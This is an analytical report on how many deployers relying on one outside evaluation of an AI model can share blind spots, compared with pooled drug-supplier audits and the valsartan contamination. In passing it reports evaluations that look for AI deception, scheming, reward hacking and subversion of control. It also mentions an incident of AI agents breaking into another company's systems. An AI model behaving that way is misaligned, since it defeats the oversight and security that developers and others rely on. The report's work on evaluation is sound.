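# Shared third-party evaluations of AI models and the risk of correlated blind spots

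## What a shared evaluation is and who relies on it

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other organisations build products and services on. The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it to others, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it in its own product or work. A leading model has thousands of deployers. Few of them can examine it closely, so many rely on an assessment by an outside group. A shared evaluation is an outside assessment that many deployers rely on.

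In an invented example, a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' notes, a bank uses it to answer questions about loan contracts, and a software firm uses it to turn specifications into code. All three read the same favourable evaluation before signing up. The evaluator worked carefully but tested only short documents, and so missed that the model sometimes drops an item from the middle of very long ones without warning. As a result, the hospital's summary omits an allergy, the bank's answer omits a penalty clause, and the software firm's code omits a security requirement.

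Doubling the evaluator's staff would not have helped, because more people would have run more tests on short documents. That makes the flaw a blind spot, a kind of flaw that an evaluation cannot find however carefully people run it. If the evaluator had tested ten long documents and happened to see no omission, that would have been bad luck, and testing a hundred might have found the flaw.

Reliance means doing less checking of one's own because someone else has evaluated the model. It comes in degrees. The hospital might skip its own trial, or it might test the summaries and leave other questions, such as those about weapons, to the evaluator. In the invented case, all three deployers skipped their own trials, which led to a joint failure, a flaw that goes undetected at every deployer at once. If the hospital had run fifty of its longest records through the model, someone would probably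 have noticed the flaw and could have warned the others.

There are decent reasons not to run that trial. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that evaluation takes a lot of time and money, and that it needs data, logs and model access which developers hold and protect. Companies that adopt AI rarely have the developer's information they would need to test a model in their own setting. Kalkar and colleagues work in evaluation and so have a stake in there being more of it, but this point is hard to dispute. They also want every finding to come with a stated scope (the model version, settings, uses and risks that the evaluation covers) and to count only within that scope.

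### How an outside evaluation runs

The developer controls access to the model, so an outside evaluation begins with a negotiation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one such agreement before the work starts. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December 2026. Its staff, whom OpenAI approves beforehand, can use a handful of models, including at least one internal to the company. They can also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

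In the testing stage that follows, Transluce will mostly examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task). It can also run some tests of its own.

OpenAI, the developer, receives the report before release and may request redactions of non-public information, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version. Transluce then publishes the report, but the agreement bars it from publishing results on internal-only models. This restriction is a loss for the public, though it has one benefit for a deployer, since everything in the published report will concern models that OpenAI has released.

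Last, deployers read the report or hear about it from somebody else, and they can miss important details. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, examined the developer Anthropic's account of the risks from AI automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, and it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A hospital's purchasing officer who hears only that METR found the risk low doesn't learn about the threshold or the date, and may not realise that the review had nothing to do with patients' notes. Even careful readers may not see all the evidence. For the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic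 redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

### Who evaluates leading models in late 2026

An outside evaluator may not be independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call evaluators independent only if they can use their own judgement and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep assessing over time. Most of the groups below only partly meet this standard.

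On 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. "Embedded" means that the assessors work inside the company, with more access than outsiders usually get. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). According to OpenAI's descriptions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will search for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which rewards shape the model's behaviour. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

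Anthropic's list of evaluators overlaps with OpenAI's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Accenture's work covers red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and will bring that experience to the evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Of all these arrangements, this is the only one whose announcement emphasizes how deployers use a model.

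Governments also test models. An international network of ten AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises, in which members divided the work instead of each running a separate evaluation. Adan and colleagues classified what each institute did and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model.

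At least two of the private groups cover more than one developer. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in September 2026 it published a summary of its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before that model's release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage in July. Tests that Apollo and OpenAI developed together in 2025 also found scheming-like behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. The autumn announcements link Goodfire, Transluce, SecureBio and Accenture to one developer each. A bank that splits its work between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model to spread its risk may therefore still depend on METR for both.

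Much of this new work also does not examine the product that the bank buys. OpenAI describes its first assessments as focused on models "during training and internal use". This focus is reasonable because, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains, outsiders until recently often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. But an evaluator who spends four months on training runs is assessing the developer's own conduct, while the hospital wants to know about the product it will use.

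### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements.

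The accord had no dates until December. Each company has now agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Their task is also slightly unclear. Under the accord they assess the company's controls, but according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety". Six companies will be hiring from a small number of qualified groups by the same date, so they will probably share evaluators more than they do now.

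Four states have laws that go further than a promise, at least on paper. Kalkar and colleagues summarise these laws, several of which concern independent verification organisations. These are expert bodies that a state approves to check AI systems against set criteria.

| Law | Enacted | What it does | What a deployer gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 797 | April 2026 | A state commission can study whether verification organisations would be feasible and useful | Nothing yet |
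| Connecticut HB 5222 | May 2026 | The state can select up to five verification organisations for a pilot, to assess AI systems against state risk standards | Possibly tests of systems in use, depending on what enters the pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Large frontier developers must undergo yearly independent audits on catastrophic risk from 2028 | An audit of the developer |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | A state agency designates verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods | A way to recognise a qualified evaluator |
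| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | A public list of auditors |

Only Illinois requires anyone to undergo an evaluation. California's SB 813 (Chapter 179), which the governor approved on 9 September, does not require a developer or deployer to hire one of the organisations it designates, according to the final text at GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The definition of a "covered audit" may also have changed before the bill was signed. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version described it as an audit or assessment of an AI system or model. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the signed laws define it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A hospital would learn more from an audit of the model than from an audit of those controls.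 But CIO Dive still describes SB 813 as covering assessments of systems and models, so the change may be smaller than Xinhua's wording suggests.

These measures offer deployers little help. Connecticut's pilot comes closest to their needs because it covers AI systems rather than developers' conduct, and California's measure will help them tell a serious evaluator from a poor one. But none of the measures requires anyone to check whether a model is fit for, say, summarising patients' notes. Kalkar and colleagues similarly criticise the enacted and proposed rules as a whole for focusing on frontier companies and catastrophic risk. The federal proposals fit that description. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, licensed organisations would assess large developers for catastrophic risk every six months.

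### Sharing a model and sharing an evaluation

People often confuse two risks when they worry about everyone depending on the same AI. The first is that many deployers share a model. If the model drops items from long documents, it does so at a hospital, a bank and a software firm alike, whichever evaluator they use. The second is that many deployers share an evaluation of the model, so they all rely on a single set of tests to catch the flaw. A deployer worried about the shared model can use another model for some of its work, or press the developer for a repair, which would reach everyone. If the shared evaluation is the concern, the deployer can keep its model but needs somebody to run different tests.

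Suppose that any one evaluation has a one-in-two chance of missing the long-document flaw. If the hospital, the bank and the software firm each commission their own, and the results are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. If they share one evaluation, the chance is one in two. Sharing does not change the model or the hospital's own chance of being misled, but it raises the chance that all three are misled together, leaving none of them to report the flaw. With a thousand deployers, the chance that all of them miss it is practically zero under separate, independent evaluations and still one in two under a shared one.

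That comparison rests on two assumptions that are unfair to sharing. The first is that a shared evaluation is no better than one the hospital could buy alone, although the combined money and bargaining power of a thousand deployers ought to buy a much deeper one. The second is that separate evaluators err independently. If all three had tested only short documents, the hospital, the bank and the software firm would have paid for three evaluations with the same blind spot. How far each assumption fails determines when many organisations can safely rely on one evaluation of the model they share.

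## How drug makers pool audits of their suppliers

Drug makers have shared audits of their suppliers for more than fifteen years, so their experience is a good test of whether many customers together get a deeper examination than one could buy alone. In a pooled audit, several customers of a supplier jointly commission and pay for a single audit. The customers often compete with each other. Like AI deployers, they depend on a product and can see how it is made only if the supplier lets them.

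### Why every buyer has to check the factory

Many drug makers buy a medicine's active ingredient, the substance that treats the patient, from another company. They test what arrives, but a chemist can easily miss a contaminant that nobody expected. In 2008 contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, killed 81 people in the United States. According to Rx-360's *About the Joint Audit Program*, industry executives then met a senior official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, and afterward formed Rx-360, a nonprofit consortium. It now has more than 130 members and a former FDA official as chief executive, according to its *Media Kit* (2026).

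European Union law requires drug makers to check their suppliers of active ingredients. They may use only ingredients that meet good manufacturing practice, the official rules for making medicines safely and consistently. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains in its *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* that the law makes the buyer responsible for this and does not require governments to routinely inspect ingredient makers. The buyer must verify compliance itself or contract someone else to do it. In practice, regulators expect an audit, in which people visit the factory, look at the equipment and go through the records.

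Separate audits become wasteful when a factory has many customers. BioPharm International reported around the time of Rx-360's launch that most drug companies' audits take two or three days and that a large supplier may receive hundreds of requests a year. Suppliers respond by limiting how many audits they accept and how much each one covers. In a case study that Rx-360 (2024) published for an anonymous supplier, one site hosts about 30 customer audits a year, presumably with much overlap in what the auditors check, and still turns many customers away. Without a pooled audit, a customer can therefore often get only a rushed audit or none at all.

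### From request to report

A drug maker first sends Rx-360 a request. If somebody has recently audited the supplier's factory, Rx-360 offers the existing report. Otherwise, the drug maker signs a form committing it to sponsor a new audit, and Rx-360 looks for other customers of the factory to share the cost. Rx-360's *Audit Sponsoring Guide* gives the usual maximum as three sponsors, though one company can pay for the whole audit. Rx-360 does not tell the sponsors who the others are.

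Next they need to agree on scope. Rx-360's members write the checklists, the sponsors add what they need, and the factory gets the combined list in advance. At one of the anonymous supplier's sites, the agreed scope was ISO 9001 (a general standard for quality management) plus Rx-360's checklists for raw materials and supply-chain security. At another, a co-sponsor tried to widen the scope a week before the start, which led to a round of negotiation that annoyed the site's staff. Such disagreements seem hard to avoid entirely, since companies that make different medicines from the same factory's products will have different concerns.

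A sponsor can also ask for something extra, such as a close look at one process. Rx-360 has the auditor answer in a separate report for that sponsor alone, according to a supplier quality manager at the drug company GSK in an Rx-360 case study (2022). Confidentiality requires this, but the most attentive sponsor may ask the best question, and the others won't find the answer in the general report. If AI evaluators worked the same way, the hospital could ask about very long documents and the bank would never see the answer.

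Rx-360 hires outside audit firms based on their expertise, their availability and the needs of the site. It handles all communication with the sponsors, so the auditor doesn't learn the sponsors' identities from their emails and the factory has one point of contact.

The factory reviews the draft report before the sponsors see it and comment on it. Staff at one of the supplier's sites were pleased to catch "a few mistakes and inaccuracies" this way. Factory staff could also use the review to argue for a finding to be softened, though nothing in the case study suggests that they did at this site.

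Auditors sort their observations into two groups, "Potentially Critical" and "Other". According to Rx-360's *Audit FAQ*, there are only two because customers grade problems differently and Rx-360 doesn't want to impose its own judgement. This approach seems right, and it would suit AI as well. A model that drops an item from a long document is dangerous in a hospital but may be only a nuisance to someone summarising meeting notes.

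Finally, the factory has to fix what the auditor found. Rx-360 tracks these corrective actions until all of them are closed, but its documents are inconsistent about whether it does this for every audit. The FAQ describes the follow-up as a required part of every audit, while the sponsoring guide describes it as optional for the sponsor. A buyer should ask whether Rx-360 followed up, because a list of problems is much less useful if nobody checked that they were fixed.

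### Selling the report again

After the audit, other companies can license the report. They can first see a redacted cover page that gives the address, date, scope and materials, but none of the findings. The full package contains the report, the auditor's qualifications, the agenda, any records of corrective actions and a closing letter. The factory must approve each company that wants a copy. Rx-360 states that its reports are not certifications and never expire, so each buyer has to decide whether a report is too old. One of the anonymous supplier's sites has an Rx-360 audit every three years to keep the report relevant.

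| Figure | Amount | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for one report, non-member | $5,000 | January 2026 |
| Licence for one report, member | $2,500 | January 2026 |
| Yearly dues, drug maker with sales of $500 million or more | $34,761 | early 2026 |
| Yearly dues, ingredient supplier | $6,957 | early 2026 |
| Sponsors per audit | usually up to three | 2026 |
| Pooled audits per year | 25 to 30 | June 2014 |

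The licence prices come from a flyer by Rx-360 (2026), and the dues from its prospectus, *Join Our International Consortium in Protecting Patient Safety* (2026). A large drug maker would need to license 14 reports a year to earn back its dues through the discount alone. Sponsoring an audit has no list price, because the cost depends on the audit's scope and the number of sponsors.

The number of audits comes from Wechsler (2014), *Supplier Audit Program Marks Progress*, written when Rx-360 hoped to pass 100 audits within a year. Rx-360's current guides and price lists don't give a newer number. The programme has probably grown. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Rx 360 International Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Consortium* show revenue rising from $1.8 million in 2020 to almost $5 million in 2024, though they don't separate audit income from dues. Sharing spread slowly at first. Martin VanTrieste,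 a founder of Rx-360 who worked at the drug company Amgen, told Wechsler that thousands of suppliers could benefit and that the programme was "not close to that". Some suppliers worried about their relations with customers, and leading manufacturers were reluctant to stop doing their own audits.

The savings look large, at least for suppliers. The anonymous supplier counted 85 licences in 2023 and estimated that they saved it $425,000, assuming that each one replaced a customer visit that would have cost it $5,000. The estimate is probably too high, since some of those 85 customers would never have got an appointment. Staff at one of the supplier's sites gave a more concrete figure of 57 working days saved. Three of them host each customer audit, so the site avoided 19 one-day visits, 17 by licensees and, apparently, two by sponsors.

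### Why competitors worried about antitrust law

Competition authorities worry when rivals share information about a common supplier. A company that learns which ingredient its rival is buying may guess what the rival plans to sell. Buyers who coordinate can also press a supplier on price or agree to drop it. Rx-360's founders considered these risks from the start. BioPharm International described an early plan in which the consortium would merge audit requests without revealing who had made them. Under another plan, members would share their existing audit reports after removing the company's name, partly to avoid breaking antitrust law.

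Rx-360 asked the US Federal Trade Commission about its supplier audit programmes and received a favourable advisory opinion. The commission found that the programmes required no exchange of competitively significant information, according to Fierce Pharma's *FTC green-lights Rx-360 supplier audits*. Banks that wanted to share an evaluation of an AI model would face a similar question, and the opinion suggests they could address it by keeping their plans for the model out of the shared file.

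Anonymity prevents sponsors from sharing concerns, so if two of them each have a faint suspicion about the same factory, neither learns of the other's. Renger (2010) describes *QPSHARE*, a European scheme for matching auditors that lets a user contact somebody else who wants to audit the same supplier. The two can then choose to reveal who they are. They might hire an outside auditor together, or each company might send one of its own auditors to the same visit. Regulators recommend two auditors for certain audits anyway, so sending one each halves the cost. It also puts people with different training and concerns in the same factory, a protection against blind spots that Rx-360's use of a single outside firm doesn't offer.

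### What the European rules ask of the buyer

EMA accepts third-party audits, and a buyer with a good one normally doesn't need to do its own. But the buyer remains responsible for the ingredient, and it must have a contract with the auditor and evidence that it checked the auditor's competence. The *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) records that EMA revised its answers on such audits in April 2025.

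A buyer also can't fulfil its duty by relying on government inspections alone. Inspection reports and certificates can help it decide which suppliers to audit first, but EMA complains that companies "sometimes confuse the role of inspectorates with their own obligations". The agency allows audits on paper, in which the buyer reviews a supplier's documents without anyone visiting, only as a temporary measure and not as a replacement for a visit.

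When several drug makers share an audit, it must cover the ingredient that each of them buys. A factory may make a dozen ingredients in several buildings, and an auditor who spent two days on one production line can tell little to a company whose ingredient comes from another.

EMA therefore expects a detailed report. The auditors should list the products, production stages and buildings they examined, and explain why they spent enough time on site. They should also record which activities they did not cover and any area the factory kept them out of. They grade each deficiency, give an overall recommendation and propose when to reassess the site.

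Someone at the drug maker must then read all this. In the EU, each drug maker has a Qualified Person who certifies every batch of medicine before the company can sell it. When a third party did the audit, the Qualified Person must make sure there is a written assessment of it that covers the contract, the scope and length of the audit, the auditors' competence, the corrective actions, how often audits will take place and any conflicts of interest. Before releasing the medicine, the Qualified Person must know that the auditors gave a positive recommendation.

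This written assessment is probably the part most worth copying for AI. A hospital purchasing officer who had to list the uses METR had examined would notice that patients' notes were not among them. The hospital might even have found the long-document flaw if the evaluator had recorded that it tested only short documents and the hospital had compared this with its own records. But the assessment works only for gaps the evaluator knows about. If the evaluator never thought about length, its report would not mention it, and the officer could complete the whole assessment without discovering the flaw.

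### Whether a buyer can rely on a report it buys later

Resale helps make pooling affordable. Without it, the two or three companies that sponsor an audit would pay for everybody else, and most customers would do better to wait for another company to sponsor one. Rx-360 addresses this by giving members who sponsor audits dollar-for-dollar credits, which they can spend on later audits and licences. GSK had earned nearly $100,000 in credits by 2022. Smith (2023), a GSK manager who also sat on Rx-360's board, explained in *Value of Rx-360* that the company often brought its final cost down to zero by sponsoring audits that others would probably license. In 2023, GSK's credits were worth more than its sponsorship costs and membership dues combined.

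The European Medicines Agency lists gain from selling audit reports among its examples of possible conflicts of interest, and specifically mentions reports that several drug makers share. At Rx-360's prices, a report with 17 licences brings in $42,500 to $85,000.

Resale income could most plausibly bias a report through the need for the factory's consent. A factory with an embarrassing report can refuse every request for a licence, so the seller earns more from reports that factories are happy to circulate. This gives the seller some reason to prefer mild reports. However, the original sponsors get the report whatever the factory thinks of it, and a seller known for soft audits would lose customers. None of the material from Rx-360, EMA or the trade press contains a case in which resale softened a finding, but a softened finding would be hard for outsiders to spot.

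The sponsors' self-interest is a bigger concern for which factories get audited than for what the audits find. GSK gains most by sponsoring audits of popular suppliers. A factory with three customers offers little chance of credits, so its customers will find pooling expensive and may get less scrutiny for their money.

EMA doesn't ban the sale of reports, but it wants auditors and contractors to declare the conflict of interest and explain how they protected the audit from it. It wants the Qualified Person to judge whether that protection is good enough. Diapharm's *How to Ensure Your Third-Party Audits Meet EMA Expectations* (2025) suggests that auditors should earn a fixed fee that doesn't depend on the result or on sales, and that the seller should be unable to change the report. Diapharm sells shared audits and is advertising its own arrangement, but the fixed fee is a sensible idea.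 Diapharm's auditing firm, Blue Inspection, is also on Smith's list of firms that audit for Rx-360, so a buyer who gets a report from both sellers, hoping for a second opinion, could end up with the same firm twice.

EMA accepts pooled audits when drug makers audit a supplier jointly, or when they hired the auditor together and "have signed the contract before the audit took place". It does not mention companies that buy a copy of the audit report a year later.

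A companion document, EMA's *Questions and answers on how should third party audit(s) be reflected* (2025), complicates this. It covers the declaration in which the Qualified Person vouches for the ingredient, and states that "the same principles" apply when drug makers share audit reports, so EMA clearly expects sharing. But one of these principles is that the buyer must give the auditor the contract. A company can sign an agreement with the auditor after an audit is finished, but that doesn't mean it commissioned the audit. *QP Declaration*, a trade commentary, warned that the document might significantly affect how companies currently handle audits.

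People in the industry read the rules differently. Diapharm interprets them as still allowing companies to buy finished reports if the Qualified Person assesses them properly. An undated trade guide, *Which External GMP Audit Reports may be used?*, raises no objection in principle, provided that the auditor is independent and looked at the right product. The testing company Intertek is more cautious. Its undated brochure, *Audit Report Purchase*, warns that inspectors in some countries may not accept a bought report, because the buyer didn't request the audit and the auditor didn't know what the buyer needed. This warning deserves more weight than Diapharm's reassurance, because Intertek sells these reports, sharing the proceeds with the first customer, and so had a financial reason to be more encouraging.

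EMA's acceptance of pooled audits does not clearly extend to reports bought afterwards. A company that buys one isn't necessarily breaking a rule, but it has a weaker case than a company that sponsored the audit and would be wise to have other evidence about the factory. Rx-360 goes further in a flyer for one supplier's customers, which promotes "replacing an onsite audit with an audit document package". When writing for legislators, Rx-360 (2026) more modestly describes third-party audits as "a complementary tool" and asks them to encourage such audits rather than require them.

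### Whether pooled audits find more

VanTrieste originally argued that a supplier will be more willing to allow a thorough audit if 50 companies come as one group. This is plausible, but Rx-360 usually brings together up to three sponsors, who have much less bargaining power than 50. Its case studies mostly report savings in money and working days. None of them compares the problems found in pooled audits with those found in single audits, and neither does EMA's guidance or the trade coverage.

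The savings don't provide that evidence, because they come from making fewer visits. At the site that saved 57 working days, one audit replaced 19 visits, assuming every licensee would have made one. The 19 auditors would have repeated much of each other's work, but one of them might have checked something the others didn't. A contaminant that everyone misses can reach patients through many companies at once, as happened with the blood-pressure drug valsartan. On the other hand, a finding in a pooled report reaches every sponsor and licensee, while a company that audits alone tends to keep its report to itself.

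Rx-360 and its suppliers could probably settle much of this with records they already have. The site that hosts about 30 customer audits a year also has a pooled one every three years. Someone could list the serious problems that customers' auditors found in the months around a pooled audit, and count how many the pooled audit missed.

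## Contamination that audits missed

Comparing customers' audits with a pooled one could show what the pooled audit missed, but not a problem that every auditor missed. For example, valsartan, a common blood-pressure medicine, contained a probable carcinogen for about six years before anyone reported it.

### A cheaper way to make valsartan

Novartis developed valsartan, whose European and US patents expired in 2011 and 2012. Many generic drug makers bought the active ingredient from Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, a Chinese manufacturer. In November 2011, Huahai approved a new process that would raise yield and lower costs, according to the FDA's *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018), a warning letter sent to the company after the contamination was discovered.

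Ordinary chemicals combined to form the contaminant in valsartan, N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen. Making valsartan involves sodium azide, which is toxic, so the manufacturer, Huahai, destroyed what was left over with sodium nitrite in acid. The process also used a solvent, dimethylformamide, which can break down into dimethylamine. Dimethylamine reacts with nitrite in acid to form NDMA. EMA's *Assessment report* (2019) gives this as the main route, though some dimethylamine may have been in the solvent from the start.

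The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines (EDQM), which certifies ingredients, had approved the new process. It told Reuters journalists Harney and Hirschler that it had known about the solvent at the time but had not expected NDMA as a by-product.

Patients took the contaminated medicine from about July 2012 to July 2018. Huahai's ingredient contained 60 parts per million of NDMA on average, 200 times the limit that EMA later set for valsartan. Harney and Hirschler counted more than 50 companies worldwide that recalled tablets made from contaminated valsartan, including Teva and Novartis's own generics arm, Sandoz. The recalls affected hundreds of European marketing authorisations, according to Citeline's *Impure valsartan API prompts recalls in EU*. Two senior FDA officials, Gottlieb and Woodcock, acknowledged in *FDA Releases Statement on Valsartan Investigation* that recalls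 covered more than half of all valsartan products in the United States by the end of August 2018.

### How much harm it did

EMA estimated the cancer risk from experiments on rats. A daily dose of 0.096 milligrams of NDMA per kilogram of body weight gives half the animals tumours. EMA assumed that risk falls in proportion to the dose, so it divided this figure by 50,000 to get the dose that would cause one extra cancer in 100,000. For a person weighing 50 kilograms, that is 96 nanograms a day over a 70-year life. Taking the same total over six years would allow 1.12 micrograms a day.

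The most contaminated tablets for which EMA had an average contained 24.1 micrograms of the contaminant at the highest daily dose. That is 21.5 times the daily amount associated with one extra cancer per 100,000 patients over six years, so EMA's *Sartan medicines* estimates 22 extra cancers per 100,000 patients who took the highest dose every day for that long. EMA thinks this method very likely overstates the risk, and a calculation it considers more realistic gave 10 to 14.

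About half of people in the EU get cancer at some point in their lives, so a doctor would not have noticed 22 more cases among 100,000 patients. The valsartan would probably have stayed on sale until somebody found the NDMA in a laboratory, whereas the contaminated heparin of 2008 killed people quickly enough for someone to investigate.

### What inspectors and auditors looked at

Harney and Hirschler found that the FDA had inspected the Huahai site three times since 2010 and that European inspectors came regularly. The provincial Chinese regulator inspected Huahai facilities ten times between January 2016 and June 2018. Philippe André, an independent auditor, visited two of them in August 2017 and found no critical concerns, but told Reuters a year later that everyone had failed.

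Some of these visits found problems, but none led to the discovery of NDMA. FDA sent Huahai lists of quality defects in November 2016 and May 2017 (Brennan, 2018, *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall*). An FDA inspector also raised concerns about the company's quality testing in 2017, but regulators took no immediate action (Edney, 2022, *Please pay attention*).

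Gottlieb and Woodcock explain why inspections missed the NDMA. On a routine visit, FDA inspectors can review the manufacturer's records of its impurity tests. The manufacturer chooses those tests based on which impurities it thinks its process might produce. Because nobody expected NDMA at these levels, manufacturers did not test for it, and inspectors had no results to review. A customer's auditor who asked for the same records would have found no NDMA results either.

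Customers can have trouble seeing even that much. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020), AESGP, a trade association for the European self-care industry, complains that some ingredient makers limit auditors' access to documents or parts of the factory. It also argues that a drug maker needs to be able to "rely fully" on a supplier whose ingredient has an EDQM certificate, since EDQM has already evaluated the supplier's confidential information.

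EDQM's certificate was much like a shared evaluation, although none of these accounts mentions a pooled audit of Huahai. One group of experts examined the process and many buyers relied on the result, so when the experts failed to foresee NDMA, all the buyers were exposed.

### Who noticed it first

In Newswire's *Update on Valsartan API* (2018), Huahai says that it found an unexpected impurity itself in early June 2018 while reviewing its manufacturing processes. According to FDA's warning letter, however, Huahai received a complaint on 6 June from a customer whose test had shown something unknown in the valsartan.

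The letter does not name the customer, but it was probably Novartis. A Novartis spokesman told Reuters that Sandoz had found NDMA during intensive testing before it expanded its purchases of valsartan, but would not name the supplier. Edney later reported that Novartis had detected NDMA in Huahai's ingredient in June 2018, though she described the testing as routine. Huahai may well have had a review under way at the same time, but a regulator's dated record of a complaint is better evidence than a statement the company issued to defend itself.

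Regulators heard about the problem only after Huahai did, which may be why EMA credited Huahai with the discovery in its 2019 assessment. Prinston, a US manufacturer, told FDA on 19 June that Huahai had detected NDMA. EMA learned of Huahai's notices to customers on 25 June, according to O'Donnell's (2019) timeline in *Incident Management*. Europe began a formal review on 5 July, and FDA announced the first US recalls on 13 July.

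Almost a year earlier, in July 2017, a Huahai scientist named Jinsheng Lin had mentioned the impurity in an email to managers. Lin was looking at a new way to make irbesartan, a related medicine, and warned that the process created an impurity similar to the NDMA "that occurs in valsartan when quenched with sodium nitrite". (Quenching is the step that destroys the leftover azide.) Lin also pointed to a 2013 patent from another Chinese company that discussed an alternative to sodium nitrite.

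The email became public in 2022, in a lawsuit by people who alleged that valsartan had given them cancer. Huahai's lawyer replied that the company could not have known from the email alone that its process would form a carcinogen, and that the Chinese text was difficult to translate. That defense is hard to accept in full, because the email names both the chemical and the step that produces it. But the email doesn't show how much NDMA Lin thought there was, or whether the managers understood the warning. As far as the record shows, a Huahai scientist was the first to write the problem down, but no one acted until a customer's laboratory raised it.

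### The unexplained peaks

The customer was running a residual-solvents test, which measures how much solvent remains in the ingredient. The instrument separates the substances in a sample and plots them as peaks on a chart. A chemist can recognise a known solvent by where its peak appears. The customer saw a peak it could not identify, and the substance turned out to be NDMA.

Huahai told FDA's inspectors that it too had known of an unidentified peak in the region where NDMA would probably appear, and that it had dismissed the peak as noise. Charts from 2012, for batches Huahai made to validate a valsartan process, also show at least one unidentified peak there. In another case, two batches of intermediates (substances made on the way to valsartan) failed a test for an unknown impurity. Huahai planned to identify the impurity but never did. It reprocessed the batches and released them for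 further production.

An unexplained peak should have prompted somebody to identify the substance. EDQM told Reuters that detecting NDMA required mass spectrometry, a sensitive technique that laboratories did not normally use in routine tests. The routine test could show that a substance was present, but Huahai needed to take a further step to learn that it was dangerous. Even after the recalls began, European inspectors criticised Huahai for not properly investigating unknown peaks in batches from its revised process, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

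FDA has given conflicting answers about whether anyone could have known of the contamination. In August 2018 Gottlieb and Woodcock wrote that regulators and industry had not fully understood how NDMA could form in this process, and that an inspection would not have identified the risk. In November the agency told Huahai that it should have assessed the new process for toxic by-products and investigated the peaks. Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* noted the contradiction. Huahai had argued that predicting NDMA required "an extra dimension over current industry practice", and FDA answered that industry practice doesn't always meet the legal standard. Yet in 2022 an FDA spokeswoman told Edney that manufacturers at the time would not have been expected to test for NDMA.

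The European drug industry federation, EFPIA, told EMA that the principles of the international guideline on such impurities would have prevented the problem if the manufacturer had applied them. But EFPIA admitted that the guideline did not exist when companies developed these medicines. Its members also had an interest in blaming one manufacturer instead of the rules they all follow.

Both answers are partly right. Predicting NDMA in 2011 would have taken unusual insight into the chemistry, which plenty of qualified people who looked at the process did not have. Hindsight also makes Huahai look worse, because FDA's inspectors already knew exactly where on the chart to look. But following up an unexplained peak took much less insight, as the customer showed in 2018, and Huahai could have done it without suspecting NDMA.

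### The same gap at other factories

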